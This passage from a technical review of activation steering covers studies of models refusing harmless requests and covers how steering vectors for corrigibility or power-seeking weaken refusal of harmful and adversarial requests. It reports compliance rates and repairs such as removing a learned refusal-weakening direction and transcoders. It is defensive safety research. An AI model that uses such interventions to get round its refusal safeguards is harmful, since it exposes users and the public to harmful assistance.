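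This average underlies the earlier result that no activation steering method beat prompting on both target strength and damage. To check whether the result depended on weighting every measure equally, the team drew a million random weightings. Prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them. When a few measures received most of the weight, this held in 89% of draws for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects may therefore find a steering method that does better than prompting.

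The choice of prompt also matters. In the main prompting method, another model writes an instruction for each target. A second method uses a fixed sentence that tells the model to bring in the target even if it makes no sense. The table compares both with other methods on the larger model, each at the one strength chosen for the best balance of target, relevance and fluency. Figures are changes on scales from 0 to 2, and the last column averages Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

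| Method | Target gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.70 |
| Steering at every layer, variable strength | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Difference-of-means steering | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.67 |

The best steering method, from Heyman and Vandeputte, expressed the target about as strongly as the fixed prompt and lost much less relevance. The tailored prompt did the least damage but had a weaker effect than either. Whether steering beats prompting on these measures therefore depends on which prompt it is compared with and how strong an effect the developer needs. How LoRA compares also depends on the model. On the smaller one, it expressed the target more strongly than the tailored prompt (1.08 compared with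 0.96).

Difference-of-means steering, the family that includes persona vectors, did poorly on this suite, but its 500 concepts are not character traits. Even the tailored prompts told the model to include the concepts where they seemed out of context, so some loss of relevance is part of the task. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé III) criticizes an earlier benchmark with this kind of target for not clearly defining which changes are unintended. The suite also applied every single-layer method at layer 20, which may not be the best layer for all of them.

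On the smaller model, weak steering with some vectors raised MMLU scores slightly, and reversing those vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss. A small disturbance would not generally produce this pattern, so the vectors probably overlap with something the test depends on. This fits the overlap explanation of side effects better than the off-manifold one.

The ranking of methods also depended on the measure. On the larger model, the methods ranked in a broadly similar order on most measures, but their ranking by refusal of harmless requests had little or no relation to most of the others, and sometimes ran the opposite way. A method that preserves knowledge and fluency may still change which requests the model refuses.

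### Harmless-looking vectors that weaken refusal

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé III tested whether steering could reduce these mistakes without weakening legitimate refusals. They compared five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion weights. To protect legitimate refusals, they included examples of the model refusing harmful requests in the data used to build the steering vectors. The table shows the results for difference-of-means steering. Safety scores run from 0 to 100. Adversarial prompts are harmful requests worded to get around refusals.

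| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety, ordinary harmful requests | Safety, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Steering made the models more useful and left ordinary refusals, mathematics, knowledge and fluency largely unchanged. The loss of safety was visible only on the adversarial prompts, and it was similar whether or not the vectors included the protective examples. Making the steering direction perpendicular to a direction for legitimate refusal reduced the loss, but safety still fell by 9 to 25 points.

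Goyal and Daumé III suggest that adversarial wording makes a harmful request resemble a harmless one inside the model, so a vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests affects both. A two-dimensional plot of Qwen's activations fits this explanation, although reducing activations to two dimensions discards most of their information.

These vectors were meant to reduce refusals, so some loss of safety is not surprising. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found a similar loss when steering for traits with no obvious connection to refusal. They steered three models towards corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking or self-awareness. Every model complied with more harmful requests on average across seven test conditions, six of them adversarial. In Llama-3.1-8B, average compliance rose from 1.5% to 12.5%,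 and compliance reached 51.2% in the worst combination of trait and condition.

Subtracting the vectors generally made the two Qwen models safer. In Llama, both adding and subtracting them could weaken refusals, so subtracting a vector does not reliably have the opposite side effect from adding it.

This side effect is awkward because safety researchers want models to be corrigible. It may occur because examples of accepting correction also show a general readiness to do what people ask. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, found the same problem without specially crafted adversarial prompts. After they steered Gemma-3-4B towards corrigibility, it complied with 45.9% of harmful requests from three standard collections, compared with 11.4% before steering.

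### Removing the part that weakens refusal

Li and Kasneci argue that much of this safety cost comes from a part of the vector that contributes little to the intended trait. If so, a developer can remove that part and keep the rest. For a steering vector v and a direction r of length 1, the repaired vector is

v* = v − r(rᵀv)

Suppose v = (4, 3), where the first coordinate strengthens corrigibility and the second weakens refusal. The repair removes v's component along r, the direction that weakens refusal. With r = (0, 1), the repaired vector is (4, 0), which keeps all of the intended effect. But if r were (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with corrigibility, the repaired vector would be (1.12, −0.84), and most of the intended effect would disappear. The repair therefore preserves the intended effect only if the two directions are nearly perpendicular.

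When r was the refusal direction that researchers had already found, removing it helped only a little, perhaps because models use several directions for refusal. Li and Kasneci instead learned r by gradient descent. Their procedure makes the steered model at least as likely as the original to begin replies to harmful requests with words typical of a refusal. It also limits changes to the trait effect and any increase in refusals of harmless requests. The table shows average compliance with harmful requests, with the worst combination of trait and condition in brackets.

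| Model | No steering | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% (43.5%) | 35.0% (63.5%) | 33.6% (61.4%) | 15.7% (29.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% (20.6%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 7.5% (20.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% (4.7%) | 12.5% (51.2%) | 10.8% (51.4%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

The repair also worked on three kinds of adversarial prompt left out of training. Both Qwen models ended up safer on average than without steering, because the training procedure rewards extra refusals of harmful requests within the other two limits.

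The repair did little to weaken the effect on the trait in most cases. The repaired vectors had 105% of the original effect in the smaller Qwen model, 113% in Llama and 88% in the larger Qwen model, where the effect of adding a vector fell to about 75%. Some values may exceed 100% partly because the general version of the formula stretches the repaired vector back to its original length. In the example, (4, 0) would become (5, 0).

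False refusals did not increase on ordinary instructions. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, the repaired vectors caused up to 4.2 percentage points more refusals than the original ones, though never more than 3.2 points above the rate without steering. This result depends on the two limits in the training procedure. When the team removed both for corrigibility in Llama, false refusals rose by 50 points and the model became less corrigible than without steering.

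In these tests, the safety cost can therefore be separated from the trait effect, but not automatically. For power-seeking in the smaller Qwen model, removing two directions made the model slightly safer than removing one but cut the trait effect by more than half. The main tests covered only three traits, which the team chose because models respond to them most reliably.

#### Replacing part of the model

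Yu and colleagues use a more invasive method, replacing the feed-forward block at the steering layer with a transcoder, a much wider network that imitates the block but activates only a few of its units at a time. During training, they steer the transcoder with a temporary vector. They reward a stronger target trait and unchanged answers to harmful requests when steering is on, and unchanged answers to all prompts when it is off. They then freeze the transcoder, discard the temporary vector and fit an ordinary steering vector to the transcoder's units.

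The table gives results for contrastive activation addition, the averaging method of Panickssery and colleagues. The corrigibility score is the average probability that the model picks the corrigible answer to a two-choice question. The harmful requests come from datasets that the team did not use in training.

| Model and measure | Original, no steering | Original, steered | Transcoder, no steering | Transcoder, steered |
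|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, corrigibility | 77.1% | 80.3% | 78.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B, harmful compliance | 11.4% | 45.9% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, corrigibility | 76.7% | 83.2% | 79.3% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful compliance | 17.2% | 25.8% | 16.3% | 14.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, corrigibility | 73.2% | 81.5% | 78.2% | 84.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B, harmful compliance | 10.9% | 32.8% | 11.1% | 12.3% |

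The transcoder removed most or all of the loss in safety, but it also made every model more corrigible with steering switched off. In Gemma-3-12B, the transcoder alone accounts for 5 of the 11 points gained over the original model. Part of the trait change is now in the weights, so steering loses one of its main advantages, that switching off the vector fully restores the original behaviour.

The method also requires a transcoder with 65,536 units for the Gemma models or 131,072 for Llama, along with further training for each trait. A simpler alternative is to include a safety term when fitting the vector, as OPIUM does. OPIUM kept harmful compliance in the original Llama at 17.4%, close to its level without steering, but left it at 38.9% in Gemma-3-4B. The team mainly measured corrigibility and harmful compliance, so the comparison does not show whether the transcoder increases false refusals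 or harms general capability.

### Baselines and missing tests

Side effects are hard to compare across studies because baselines differ, even for the same model. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.5% of harmful requests in Li and Kasneci's tests and 17.2% in those of Yu and colleagues, who used different requests and a different judge. A compliance rate of 12.5% is therefore a serious failure in the first study but would be an improvement in the second.

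Even within one study, the model that seems more affected can depend on how the change is expressed. In the over-refusal experiment, safety on adversarial prompts fell from 92 to 77 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 60 to 44 in Gemma-2-2B. The losses are almost equal in points, but Gemma's is larger as a share of the original score, at 27% compared with 16%. Llama seems more affected if we compare the relative increase in unsafe responses, because its unsafe share nearly tripled, from 8 to 23, while Gemma's rose by less than half, from 40 to 56. Reporting the scores before and after steering avoids the ambiguity.

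Researchers have tested weight arithmetic for fewer kinds of side effects than they have steering. The suite by Yang and colleagues includes LoRA and full fine-tuning but neither task vectors nor contrastive weight steering. The main comparison of weight edits on evil, hallucination and sycophancy used coherence, MMLU and GSM8K to check for side effects. *C-ΔΘ* measured refusals of harmful and harmless requests, but refusal was its target behaviour. *Persona Cartography* tested personality adapters against jailbreaks on only one model.

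A weight edit that scores better than steering on capability tests is therefore not necessarily safer. An edit built from a steering vector pushes activations in the same direction as the vector, so it could weaken refusals in the same way. Changes made during training need checking too, since the audit of preventative steering found large shifts in refusal that did not show up in MMLU scores. Developers using any of these methods should apply the change at the strength they intend to use, then compare the changed model with the original on harmful requests, adversarial prompts and harmless requests that sound dangerous.
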